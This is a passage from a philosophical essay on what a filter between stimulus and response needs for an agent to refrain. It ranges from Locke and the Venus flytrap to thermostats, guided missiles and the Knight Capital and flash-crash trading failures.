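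The proposal gives up control over whether one pauses. If suspension is only something that fails to happen, it is unclear why anyone should blame the drunkard for not suspending his desire, and blame was the reason Locke introduced suspension. The proposal also can't explain refraining by itself, because a bidder who is still undecided when the hammer falls hasn't decided to bid, but hasn't refrained from bidding either.

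### Suspension prompted by another desire

Leibniz's remark about contrary inclinations suggests instead that one desire suspends another. In *Locke on the Motivation to Suspend Desire* (2021), Leisinger argues that we suspend our desires out of a desire to avoid the harm that acting too hastily might cause. Locke gives this view some support when he says that the same force that drives us to pursue true happiness also establishes suspension. Nobody has to choose to want happiness, so the regress stops with that desire.

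If the cautious desire must be the most pressing one a person has, then the drunkard can suspend his desire to drink only when he already cares more about avoiding a mistake than about drinking, and in that case he hardly needs to. *Locke on the Motivation to Suspend Desire* rejects the assumption that it must be the most pressing, but then needs another explanation of how a weaker desire can hold back a stronger one. Perhaps it can because waiting means giving up so little. A man who agrees to think for five minutes before he goes to the tavern can still go, so his desire to drink may not make it very hard to wait.

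This answer concedes that a person who suspends her desires is still moved by some desire, and that her pause results from the competition between her desires. A determinist can accept this. *Locke's Compatibilism* defends a deterministic reading of Locke along these lines, and notes that his disciple Anthony Collins had already seen that such a reading was possible. For Steward, by contrast, a person does not settle whether to pause if her desires made the pause inevitable.

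Molyneux thought it harsh to damn a man for not understanding enough, and it may be no less harsh to damn him for not being cautious enough if he didn't choose how cautious to be.

### Suspension as a trained response

Pausing may be an automatic response to conflict rather than something anyone chooses. Walsh and Lennon find this view in both Malebranche and Locke, along with the idea that suspension is an absence. For Malebranche, a person starts to look further as soon as she sees that a good is insufficient. For Locke, on their reading, she starts to deliberate when something she wants now conflicts with the more distant goods she has made part of her idea of happiness. Conflict between responses also slows people down in laboratory tasks, without their deciding to.

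Whether someone notices the conflict depends largely on her upbringing and habits. Malebranche thought that people who see things rightly usually do so because they were lucky in their parents, teachers and communities. He also thought that hunger, fatigue or strong emotion can defeat even the best habits, which would explain why the same person stops to think one day and not the next. His view fits Leibniz's advice to prepare the mind in advance.

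An automatic pause avoids both Edwards's regress and the circle in Locke's theory, because it needs neither a decision to pause nor an earlier examination. But it also means that a person deserves less credit for pausing and less blame for failing to. She may have helped to form her own habits, but she did so using existing habits, and the earliest came from other people.

This consequence is easier to accept for someone who cares about agency and not about ultimate responsibility. Suppose a man's parents taught him to count to ten whenever he was angry, and he now starts counting before he has decided anything. If his anger has faded by ten and he has forgotten what he was going to shout, he hasn't refrained from shouting. But if he remembers at seven that his daughter is asleep next door and keeps quiet for her sake, he has refrained, even though he never chose to start counting.

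## What a filter between stimulus and response must contain

A man who counts to ten when he is angry gains a few seconds, but counting doesn't give him a reason to shout or to keep quiet. If he keeps quiet because his daughter is asleep, he must have held the shout back while he thought about what it would do, and that thought must have affected whether he shouted. It is easiest to see which of these steps a filter needs by starting with one that has hardly any of them.

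### The Venus flytrap

The open leaf of a Venus flytrap stores elastic energy, like a set mousetrap. When an insect bends one of the sensory hairs on its inner surface, an electrical signal spreads across the leaf, but the leaf stays open. If a second signal follows soon enough, the leaf snaps shut in a fraction of a second. *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials to Induce Sodium Uptake* (Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues, 2016) gives the maximum time between signals as 15 to 20 seconds, and *The power of ionic movements in plants* (Hedrich and Kreuzer, 2025) gives it as 30.

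Waiting for the second signal helps the plant avoid closing its trap on nothing. *Comparative transcriptomics of Venus flytrap (Dionaea muscipula) across stages of prey capture and digestion* (2024) reports that photosynthesis in a closed trap drops almost to zero for a while. An empty trap also takes several days to reset. The counting continues after the trap has closed. Böhm and colleagues recorded an average of 63 signals in the first hour from traps that had caught crickets. When they bent the hairs themselves, it took more than three signals to switch on the genes for digestive enzymes, and further signals switched them on more strongly.

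Whether a Venus flytrap closes depends on the number of signals its hairs produce, so the usual account that it closes after two touches is only roughly right. Burri, Saikia and colleagues (2020), in *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation to trigger Venus flytrap closure*, bent the hairs with a small robot. A single touch at moderate speed could produce two signals and close the trap, while two very light touches might produce only one signal between them. A hair bent and held for 30 seconds produced one signal, and none of the eleven traps tested this way closed. Heat can also close the trap. Hedrich and Kreuzer describe traps that produced one signal when rapid heating reached 37°C and another at 55°C, and then closed. This response may protect the hairs from wildfires.

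*How (not) to Talk to a Plant* (2024) models the flytrap as an automaton, a device that moves between a few fixed states depending on its next input. The model needs only two inputs, signal and no signal. It doesn't represent an insect, the alternative of staying open, or what the plant would gain by closing. So the flytrap waits and counts, but it doesn't compare anything. Still, what happens during those 30 seconds determines whether the leaf closes, so the wait is more than a delay. If a filter is anything that lets some prompted responses through and stops others, the flytrap has one.

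A sceptic could object that the real stimulus is the pair of signals, so the first signal alone prompts no response for the leaf to hold back. The same sceptic suspected that a dog trained to wait for a signal before eating a treat has nothing to hold back either. The suspicion is more plausible for the leaf, because it shows no sign of straining to close, while the dog strains toward the treat.

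### Holding the response and seeing the options

A fuller filter first needs a hold, which keeps a prompted response available without letting it happen. Without a hold, thinking comes too late to prevent the response. A woman who sends an angry email and then considers whether it was wise may reason well, but she can no longer stop the email and can only apologize for it.

The American philosopher John Dewey, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), says that deliberation begins when a habit and a new impulse interfere with each other. It takes force to stop a habit or impulse once it is going, and Dewey thinks another habit supplies this force. That fits the view that pausing is a trained response, and it means a hold doesn't require a separate act of will. But both tendencies must survive the conflict, or there would be nothing left to release. On Dewey's account they do survive, and because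 they are blocked from outward action, they play out in turn in imagination.

A filter that works by comparison also needs a representation of options. This part takes in the prompt and the situation and produces a set of things the agent could do, including doing nothing, which is easy to leave out. In an example from *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus, with a 0.8 chance of rain. Getting wet is worth -10 and exercise +5, so walking is worth -5 in the rain and +5 if it stays dry, for an expected value of -3. The person should take the bus if its expected value is higher.

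But suppose the bus is so late that it scores -4. Walking then scores higher, so the person walks and probably gets soaked. If the errand could have waited, staying at home would have scored 0, but that option wasn't on the list. Someone who always chose this way could compare routes very carefully and still never refrain from going out.

Refraining requires choosing to leave something undone, and it is hard to see how an agent could do that without representing inaction as one of its options. Inaction that merely happens because no other option is good enough doesn't require this. The flytrap, for example, stays open without representing staying open.

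When there are several options, something also has to select among them. Spurrett argues in *Affording Affordances* that a system of preferences is a good general solution. The philosopher Daniel Dennett opens *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975) with a similar thought from the poet Paul Valéry, who said that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and another to choose. Valéry meant two sides of the same person. The two jobs have to be separate enough that a person can come up with an idea and then reject it.

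### A forecast of what each option would bring

A forecast receives an option, together with what the agent knows, and produces an expectation of what would follow. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes a tower of creatures that differ in how they test what they do:

- Darwinian creatures have a fixed design, and natural selection does the testing.
- Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. This works well unless one of the early mistakes kills them.
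- Popperian creatures test actions on an inner model first and discard the bad ones. Karl Popper said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead.
- Gregorian creatures, which Dennett names after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also stock the model with things that others have designed, above all words.

Dennett argues that the inner model must contain a lot of information about the world, or testing actions against it would not be worthwhile. But it can't be a replica, since a miniature stove in the head that was hot enough to burn a miniature finger would be no help. The model only has to favor, more often than not, actions that would turn out well if performed.

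Dennett's favorite experiment shows what behavior can look like without such a model. Beavers can't stand the sound of running water, and when a researcher played recordings of it through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. A person building a dam would have checked whether there was any water to hold back.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to be a Popperian creature. In some of Dennett's writings, a creature qualifies if it uses any information from the environment to filter which new behaviors it tries, so fish qualify. Godfrey-Smith replies that simple conditioning would meet this standard. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, learns to avoid food that has made it sick. Perhaps the worm turns away because the taste now triggers a feeling of unease. If so, experience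 has given the worm a filter, but the worm doesn't foresee that it will be ill.

Godfrey-Smith therefore requires something inside the creature that assesses the consequences of an action before the creature performs it. People can do this, and it isn't clear that any other animal can, though some mammals and birds might. He suggests it may depend on understanding causes. An animal that has seen wind shake a branch and fruit fall could learn to look for fruit on windy days. Realizing that it could shake the branch itself requires more than that. In a similar experiment, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box. The children worked out a shortcut from watching the box, and the crows didn't.

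He seems right about Dennett's tower, since an inner test that doesn't assess consequences tests very little. But this doesn't show that every filter needs a forecast, because an agent could in principle look up the best response to each situation in a table. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* replies that in any complex environment the table would be impossibly large, because it would need a separate entry for every combination of weather, timetable and goal. That is a good practical reason to expect forecasts in creatures that face many new situations, but it gives no reason to expect them in a flytrap.

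Some reasons for holding back also have little to do with consequences. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard borrows a case from Plato in which someone has another person's weapon. He might refuse to return it because the owner has gone mad and may hurt somebody, which requires looking ahead. Or he might refuse because he wants it for himself, and he can see what is wrong with that without predicting anything. So deliberation requires some understanding of what each option involves, and a forecast is usually the largest part of it.

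### A standard other than the strength of the prompt

The next part receives the options, along with what the agent expects from each, and ranks them. If it ranks them only by the strength of each impulse, the agent acts on the strongest one, just as it would have without considering the others.

The flytrap has a standard of this crude kind, since it closes once it has been stimulated enough. Such a threshold stops weak impulses and lets strong ones through. A bad-tempered man who worked the same way would hold back his grumbles but still scream when he was angry enough.

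A strong desire can also spoil a person's forecast of what an action will lead to. Someone who badly wants to go to the tavern will picture the company and forget the next day's headache. Dewey thought that a choice is unreasonable when one object grows in the imagination until it leaves no room for anything else. Following William James, he added that passion keeps the imagination on whatever feeds it. Oliver Cromwell, he said, indulged in fits of anger when he wanted to do things that his conscience wouldn't justify.

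But Dewey looked for the remedy within desire, not in a standard separate from it. He thought being reasonable depends on how a person's desires fit together. It takes sympathy to check hatred, and it takes curiosity, caution and respect for other people's freedom to keep sympathy from turning into meddling, so he concluded that we need more passions rather than fewer. He also thought we deliberate because we already have more preferences than we can satisfy, not because we start out indifferent and need to form one.

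Korsgaard, by contrast, says that when you deliberate, it is as if there were something over and above your desires, which is you, and which chooses among them. She doesn't take this to prove that a separate self exists, and she admits that from the outside it may look as if the strongest desire simply wins. Her claim is about the point of view of someone deliberating, so it may be compatible with Dewey's account of what happens when someone deliberates.

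Both accounts provide what a filter needs, which is a way for a weaker impulse to override a stronger one. The angry man's wish to let his daughter sleep may be much weaker than his wish to shout and still matter more to him. An impulse's strength can also be relevant, since a strong thirst is usually a good reason to drink.

### A verdict, and what a pause is worth

The verdict takes the ranking as input and either releases the response or cancels it, and it must be capable of both. A filter that always released the response would only delay it, like a committee that hears every objection and then approves every application.

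A verdict can also vary without affecting what the agent does. An addict who hates his craving may conclude every morning that he shouldn't take the drug, and take it anyway. Hedrich and Kreuzer describe a much simpler failure in a mutant flytrap called *dyscalculia*. Touching its hairs produces normal signals, but the leaf doesn't close after two of them. Occasional failure doesn't show that part of the filter is missing. Korsgaard, following Joseph Butler, distinguishes the power of reflection from its authority, and notes that people who ignore their own conclusions punish themselves with guilt and regret. But if a person's conclusions never affected what she did, she would have no working filter.

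"Either way" here means that the verdict would have been different if the agent had expected something different or ranked things differently. Steward would also require that the agent could have gone the other way with everything the same. That may matter for other reasons, but a filter can do its sorting without it.

A small calculation shows what the sorting is worth. A guest at dinner thinks of a joke about her host. If he is in the mood for it, telling the joke is worth +10 to her. If he isn't, it will spoil the evening, which is worth -20. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that he is in the mood. Telling the joke at once is then worth

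0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-20) = -2,

and saying nothing is worth 0.

Suppose she looks at his face first and tells the joke only if he looks cheerful. Whichever mood he is in, she judges it correctly 80% of the time.

| His mood | How he looks | Probability | What she does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Cheerful | 0.48 | Tells the joke | +4.8 |
| Good | Gloomy | 0.12 | Keeps quiet | 0 |
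| Bad | Cheerful | 0.08 | Tells the joke | -1.6 |
| Bad | Gloomy | 0.32 | Keeps quiet | 0 |

The total is 3.2. The joke gets less funny as she waits, so she has to subtract that loss. If the loss is less than 3.2, pausing is better than either speaking at once or giving up on the joke.

If her impression is right only 50% of the time, she learns nothing from his face. The chance that he is in the mood is still 0.6, so her best choice is still to say nothing, and all the pause adds is the loss from the delay. If she trusted her impression anyway, she would do even worse, because following it is worth -1 before subtracting that loss.

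More generally, if her impression is right with probability *q* in either mood, following it is worth 14*q* - 8. This is 6 if she is never wrong and zero if she is right about 57% of the time. Below that, she should ignore her impression even if looking involves no loss.

A pause gets its value from discrimination, and the waiting itself only reduces the payoff. The 3.2 comes from the guest doing one thing when the host is in a good mood and mostly another when he isn't. Being right often isn't quite what matters. An optimist who finds every host cheerful will be right 60% of the time, but she will always tell the joke, so her pause leaves her with -2 minus the penalty for looking. Someone whose impressions were wrong 80% of the time could do as well as the first guest by learning to do the opposite of what they suggested.

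Because anger often fades by itself, counting to ten can stop a man from shouting even if his judgment doesn't improve. If his anger fades every time, he never shouts, like the guest who never tells a joke. That is worth 0, which is better than -2, but he would also stay silent when he needed to shout a warning. If he thinks more clearly once he is calmer, waiting helps by making him better at telling when he should shout and when he shouldn't.

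In a later chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey objects to the idea that deliberation is a calculation of profit and loss. He thinks its purpose is to untangle activities that interfere with each other. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* also grants that real agents seldom calculate exactly. But the guest doesn't have to calculate anything for the result to hold, because it concerns only how much better off she will be, on average, if she looks first.

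### When to stop considering

A filter must contain a rule for when to stop deliberating. A guest deciding whether to tell a joke can't study her host's face all evening. Based on her deliberation so far, the rule determines whether she continues or acts on what she has. Without it, she will still be weighing the joke when the party ends.

For Dewey, deliberation stops by itself. A person deliberates as long as she imagines obstacles to a course of action, and acts once she imagines none. This explains how she can choose without a further decision to choose. But it is a poor guide to how long she ought to think, because wishful thinking can hide real obstacles, and an anxious person can always imagine another one. Dewey recognized the second problem, writing that there are vices of reflection as well as of impulse, and that people can come to enjoy reflection too much or become afraid of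 the responsibility of deciding.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald approached the problem in 1991 by treating each further piece of thinking as an action whose benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. The benefit depends on the chance that the thinking will change what one does for the better, so thinking that can't change the decision has no value.

Suppose the guest has looked once and has time for one more look, which is equally reliable and whose errors are independent of the first's. If her host looked cheerful the first time, the chance that he is in the mood has risen to about 0.86, and telling the joke is now worth about 5.7. A second look would raise this to about 6.3, because she could still stay silent if he then looked gloomy. It is therefore worth taking only if the drawbacks of looking again amount to less than about 0.6. If he looked gloomy the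 first time, a second look is worth nothing, because even if he then looked cheerful, the chance that he is in the mood would only return to its original level, at which silence is the better choice.

Working out whether another look is worthwhile also takes time, which threatens a regress like those that arise for Locke's power of suspension. A habit or a fixed limit can end the regress without further thought. The flytrap has such a limit, since the first signal expires after about half a minute.

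### The smallest filter and the fullest

A filter can do without most of these parts. It only has to delay the response, detect some difference between cases, and make the response depend on that difference. The flytrap does all three. Natural selection in effect did the forecasting and ranking in advance, leaving the plant with a simple rule. Because the flytrap benefits from pausing without forecasting or ranking anything itself, the value of a pause can't show that an agent must do either.

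The claims that one might make about agency call for different sets of parts:

| Part | Any filter | Refraining by means of a filter | Holding back after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on the response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Options, including doing nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast | No | Not always | Usually |
| Standard other than strength | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict that can go either way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
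| Rule for when to stop | No | No | Yes |
| Ability to question the standard | No | No | Disputed |

Refraining doesn't always require a forecast, since a walker who sees a snake may stop before picturing a bite. The standard is the entry most open to challenge, because someone might say that a dog refrains from eating if its fear of punishment is simply stronger than its hunger. But if strength alone always decided what the dog did, it would be hard to distinguish its choosing not to eat from one impulse overriding another.

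Anyone who thinks that having a filter is enough to make something an agent would have to count flytraps as agents. The example is compatible with the view that agents need filters, but it suggests that the filter itself explains rather little about agency, and that the options and the standard, which the flytrap lacks, explain most of it.

### Questioning the standard

The most demanding part of the filter is the ability to examine the standard itself and either endorse or change it. A man who judges every invitation by whether it will advance his career might one day ask whether that is a good way to choose his friends. Without this ability, he could still choose efficiently, but by a standard he had never examined.

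Frankfurt thought that something like this ability distinguishes persons from other creatures. According to Pomona College's course notes on his 1971 paper, a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take any. If he also wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. An unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him to act, but a wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires does.

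Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals, young children and some adults as wantons, which have no view about which of their desires should move them. But he allows that wantons can be rational, and that some animals seem to deliberate and make decisions based on prior thought. A wanton could therefore have every other part of the filter. On Frankfurt's account, lacking such a view keeps a wanton from being a person but not from being an agent.

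Korsgaard starts from what she calls the reflective structure of the human mind. She writes that a lower animal's "perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will," but that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. Once they ask, they can't go forward until they have an answer, at least while they are reflecting. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel's comment on her lectures, notes that what we learn by reflecting always gives us a new decision to make, though only about things we can decide, which don't include whether to be mortal.

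On Korsgaard's account, a person ends this reflection by asking whether someone like her could make it a law to act on such a desire. The answer depends on the identities she values, such as being a friend, a citizen or a member of a profession. A psychiatrist with a good story about a patient keeps it to herself because a psychiatrist doesn't betray a confidence. Korsgaard concludes that a human being can act like a wanton but can't be one, because someone who follows every desire as it arises treats the desire of the moment as a reason, and so is committed to a principle. This is hard to believe of a man who absentmindedly finishes a bag of crisps. He could have asked himself whether wanting another crisp was a reason to eat it, but he doesn't seem to have taken a view.

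The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks plans serve as the filter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people have "self-governing policies" about which desires to treat as reasons when they deliberate. For example, a book critic might have a policy of giving no weight to envy when she reviews her friends' novels. Bratman thinks such a policy can represent her own standpoint because it helps unify her life over time, and she can still reconsider it.

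This gives Bratman an answer to a problem for Frankfurt. If a first-order desire needs the approval of a second-order one, the second would seem to need the approval of a third, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that the series can end when a person is wholehearted, meaning no longer divided about what she wants. Bratman can say that the critic's policy gets its authority from its role in her life, not from the approval of a further desire. On his view, she also doesn't need to step back every time she feels envious, because she settled the question when she adopted the policy.

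These philosophers give little support to the idea that an agent must be able to question its standard. Frankfurt uses this ability to distinguish persons from other agents. Bratman is describing "full-blown agency", which suggests that there are lesser kinds. Korsgaard says that animals engage in conscious activities, even though they don't reflect on them. Groups may be another example. *Persons, Agents and Wantons* argues that any competent group agent must be a wanton, contrary to Arthur Applbaum's view that a government can be a free moral agent. If that is right, either agents don't need second-order volitions or no group is a competent agent.

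The best reason to include the ability to question one's standards is that an agent without it seems stuck with whatever standards it was given. A guard dog judges visitors by a standard that came from its breeding and training, and it can't ask whether that standard is a good one. People also get their first standards from others, and when they question one, they rely on another that they didn't choose either. Questioning a standard lets a person correct it, which is a great advantage, but it doesn't make her the source of all her standards. If people can act on standards they didn't create, it is hard to see why the dog can't do so when it recognizes a visitor and decides not to bark.

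## Thermostats, guided missiles and trading programs

Machines get their standards from engineers, and some reach their goals far more reliably than a guard dog does. If agency were a matter of reaching goals, those machines would be excellent agents. Anyone who thinks agency requires the capacity to refrain has to reject that account of agency and explain what a machine that nearly always succeeds could be missing.

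### Optimisation power

Optimisation power is how strongly a process pushes the world into a small set of outcomes that rank high by some standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring it by ranking all the possible outcomes and counting those that are at least as good as the one that happened:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

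The best of 1,024 outcomes therefore represents 10 bits, and each further bit halves the size of the target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes represents 2 bits.

The result depends on whose ranking one uses. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, some ranking puts exactly that sequence first, and by that ranking the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if it shortens our description of what happens. Stating the coin's supposed goal would take as long as listing the flips.

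Some processes score very high on this measure but don't seem to be agents. Natural selection has produced eyes and flytraps, which a random arrangement of the same molecules would practically never match. But a variant that leaves more offspring than its rivals spreads even if it will later ruin the species, and nothing in the process could hold it back for that reason. A route planner is another example. If a journey passes twenty junctions with two ways on from each, there are 1,048,576 routes, so finding the fastest scores 20 bits, but the planner only displays the route.

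Suppose a bad chess player has 32 legal moves. She reaches out to take a pawn, suspects a trap, pulls her hand back, thinks for a while and plays the sixteenth best move. That move scores 1 bit, and the worst move would have scored zero. Yet in either case, pulling her hand back is a clear case of refraining.

She scores so low only because the count covers legal moves. Very few of the ways she could have moved her arm in that minute end with a bishop standing upright on a permitted square, so if we count arm movements instead, she is a powerful optimiser. Her case shows that more bits don't mean more agency, but it doesn't show that an agent could have no optimisation power. Yudkowsky never claimed that more bits mean more agency. He doesn't even equate bits with intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimisation across many domains.

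The measure also captures restraint poorly. It can count outcomes equally or weight them by how likely they were without the optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that the baseline could be what happens if one doesn't act, and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers a reference agent that always does nothing. Suppose a dinner guest holds back a joke that would have ruined the evening, and her silence was certain to lead to a pleasant one. If the baseline is doing nothing, the pleasant evening was certain anyway, so she scores log₂ 1 = 0, the same as a guest who had fallen asleep at the table. To give her credit, we would need a baseline that includes what people blurt out when tempted.

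### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature and turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The heater changes the temperature, which changes the next reading, in a loop called feedback.

If a thermostat set to 20 degrees switched the heater on and off at exactly that temperature, it would do so constantly. Thermostats therefore have a dead band, a range around the set temperature in which they change nothing. With a band of half a degree each way, the heater comes on at 19.5 and stays on until 20.5. When the room has cooled to 19.8, the thermostat does nothing, even though the room is colder than the set temperature. This is only a threshold for the strength of the prompt, like the bad-tempered man's, although it may look like patience.

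Air conditioners often have a timer as well as a thermostat. After a compressor stops, the refrigerant on one side of it stays at high pressure for a few minutes, and starting against that pressure strains the motor. The timer therefore blocks a restart for perhaps three minutes, even if the thermostat signals for cooling.

If the timer stores the thermostat's call for cooling and starts the compressor after three minutes regardless, it only adds a delay. But it might start the compressor only if the thermostat is still calling for cooling after three minutes. If somebody has opened a window and the room has cooled by then, the compressor stays off. A machine with this second kind of timer has a filter, in the same thin sense as the flytrap.

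Unlike the dead band, the timer works the same way however strong the prompt is. It blocks any restart for three minutes, whether the room is at 26 degrees or 35, and then allows it. The timer protects the motor, but it doesn't give the machine a standard other than strength, because it doesn't rank waiting above starting. An engineer weighed the life of the motor against the comfort of people in a hot room when setting the delay, and the machine only applies it.

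### The guided missile

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behavior purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event.

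By this definition, not every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. People use guns for a purpose, but they can also fire them at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose of its own, because signals from the target correct its course. This is negative feedback, which limits movements that would otherwise overshoot. Without enough damping, each correction overshoots further than the last and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he brings a glass of water to his mouth.

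So feedback already involves a kind of restraint, but it limits only how far the torpedo turns, not whether it attacks. Someone could argue that agency needs no other kind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes a similar point about the limits of feedback control in general. Feedback explains how a system steers by a target once that target is active, but not which of several targets should become active, or whether the system should hold back. The 1943 paper seems to leave the same gap. It says that when we pick up a glass, we select a purpose and the movements follow automatically, but the theory of feedback is about the movements, not the selection.

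Now suppose engineers give an anti-ship missile an abort rule. On its final approach it estimates the probability *p* that the target is a warship and not a ferry, and if *p* is below 0.9, it dives into the sea. They might have chosen 0.9 because they value hitting a warship at +10, hitting a ferry at -100 and losing the missile at -1. Carrying on is then worth

10*p* - 100(1 - *p*) = 110*p* - 100,

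which is more than -1 only if *p* is greater than 0.9.

Unlike feedback alone, the rule lets the missile call off an attack already under way, in some cases but not others. The strength of the stimulus doesn't determine when it does so, since a ferry with hot engines may strongly attract a heat-seeking missile and still trigger the rule.

The engineers compared attacking with diving, but the missile still only compares *p* with 0.9. This matters only when circumstances change. If the water below is full of small boats, diving might be worth -50, and attacking would be better whenever *p* is above about 0.45. If *p* is 0.8, a missile with the fixed rule would dive, whereas one that represented both options and scored them afresh would attack. The second missile is a better candidate for something that can refrain, even though it attacks in this case.

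### Knight Capital's missing counter

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a trading program that lost its ability to stop. Knight, a large American stockbroker, accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings. Knight's router took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the markets until it had filled the parent orders.

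Years earlier, the router had included a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares already bought or sold and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying the signal reached that server and started Power Peg. Because its counter no longer worked, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

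Several other things might have stopped the router. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but didn't pass this to the router. While trying to fix the problem, staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function started on those too.

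Knight's loss is an engineering lesson about powerful systems that can't hold back, but it has little bearing on agency. With the counter in place, the router would have stopped at the right number of shares, as a cistern stops filling when the float rises. A programmer moved the counter in 2005, and nobody would say that the router was an agent before that change but not after it.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

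A pause had worked much better two years earlier, during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their executive summary.

At 2:32 that afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. When the company had sold on this scale before, partly by hand and with programs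 that also factored in price and time, the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Craig Donohue, the exchange's chief executive, testified that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second (Donohue, 2010, *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*). The price was slightly higher when trading reopened and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

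The exchange, which has an interest in the matter, credits the pause with the recovery. In their summary, the regulators say only that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those seconds. Still, the timing is striking, and the exchange's explanation is plausible. No trades could take place, but CME Group (2010) points out that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The pause involved no deliberation of its own, so if it helped, it was because other people and programs could respond in the meantime.

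The fund's program, however, went on selling until about 2:51, while prices rose rapidly. Some individual shares also kept falling, and more than two minutes after the pause, Accenture traded at one cent. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) blames the New York Stock Exchange for not using its circuit breaker. According to Donohue, the exchange did slow trading in Accenture, but orders went instead to other markets without a similar rule.

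The crash also shows that holding back can do harm. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. They considered whether the data were wrong, how much they had already lost and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. Each withdrawal may have been sensible, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers.

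### Three ways to stop an order

Something outside the program may stop it. An exchange can suspend trading, as CME did, and FIA's *Best Practices for Exchange Volatility Control Mechanisms* (2023) mentions other tools, including kill switches and limits on the number of messages. This is inhibition, but the program contributes nothing to it, just as the woman contributes nothing to her silence when a friend claps a hand over her mouth.

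A program may also contain a fixed limit, such as Knight's counter or the thresholds that paused trading firms' systems. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes similar pass-or-fail checks that reject an order on its way to an exchange if it is too large, exceeds a credit limit or has a price too far from the market. A firm could put the same checks inside its own program. The program would then have its own filter, but the checks would work exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that moving them could make the program an agent.

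A more sophisticated program could evaluate an order and withhold it. Suppose it receives a signal that a share price is about to fall by 5 cents, so that selling 10,000 shares now would save $500. It also estimates how far its own selling would push the price down. In a busy market, it estimates a loss of 3 cents a share, or $300, which leaves a gain of $200, so it sells. In a thin market, it receives an equally strong signal but estimates a loss of 12 cents a share, or $1,200. Selling would then leave it $700 worse off than not selling, so it cancels the order.

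| Part of a filter | Thermostat with a timer that rechecks | Missile with a fixed abort rule | Program that weighs orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on the response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Options, including doing nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Forecast | No | Of the target's path at most | Yes |
| Standard other than strength | No | A fixed cut-off | Expected gain |
| Verdict that can go either way | Yes | Yes | Yes |

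The program that weighs orders is ordinary software, and its filter lets it meet every condition for refraining. It is able to sell, the market is open, selling is one of the options it represents, and its own control over its orders keeps it from selling. Those conditions were enough to count the dog that waits for its treat as refraining. Whether the program really refrains depends on whether its comparison amounts to a choice. Steward would object that the program could not have done otherwise with the same inputs, but a compatibilist can't use this objection.

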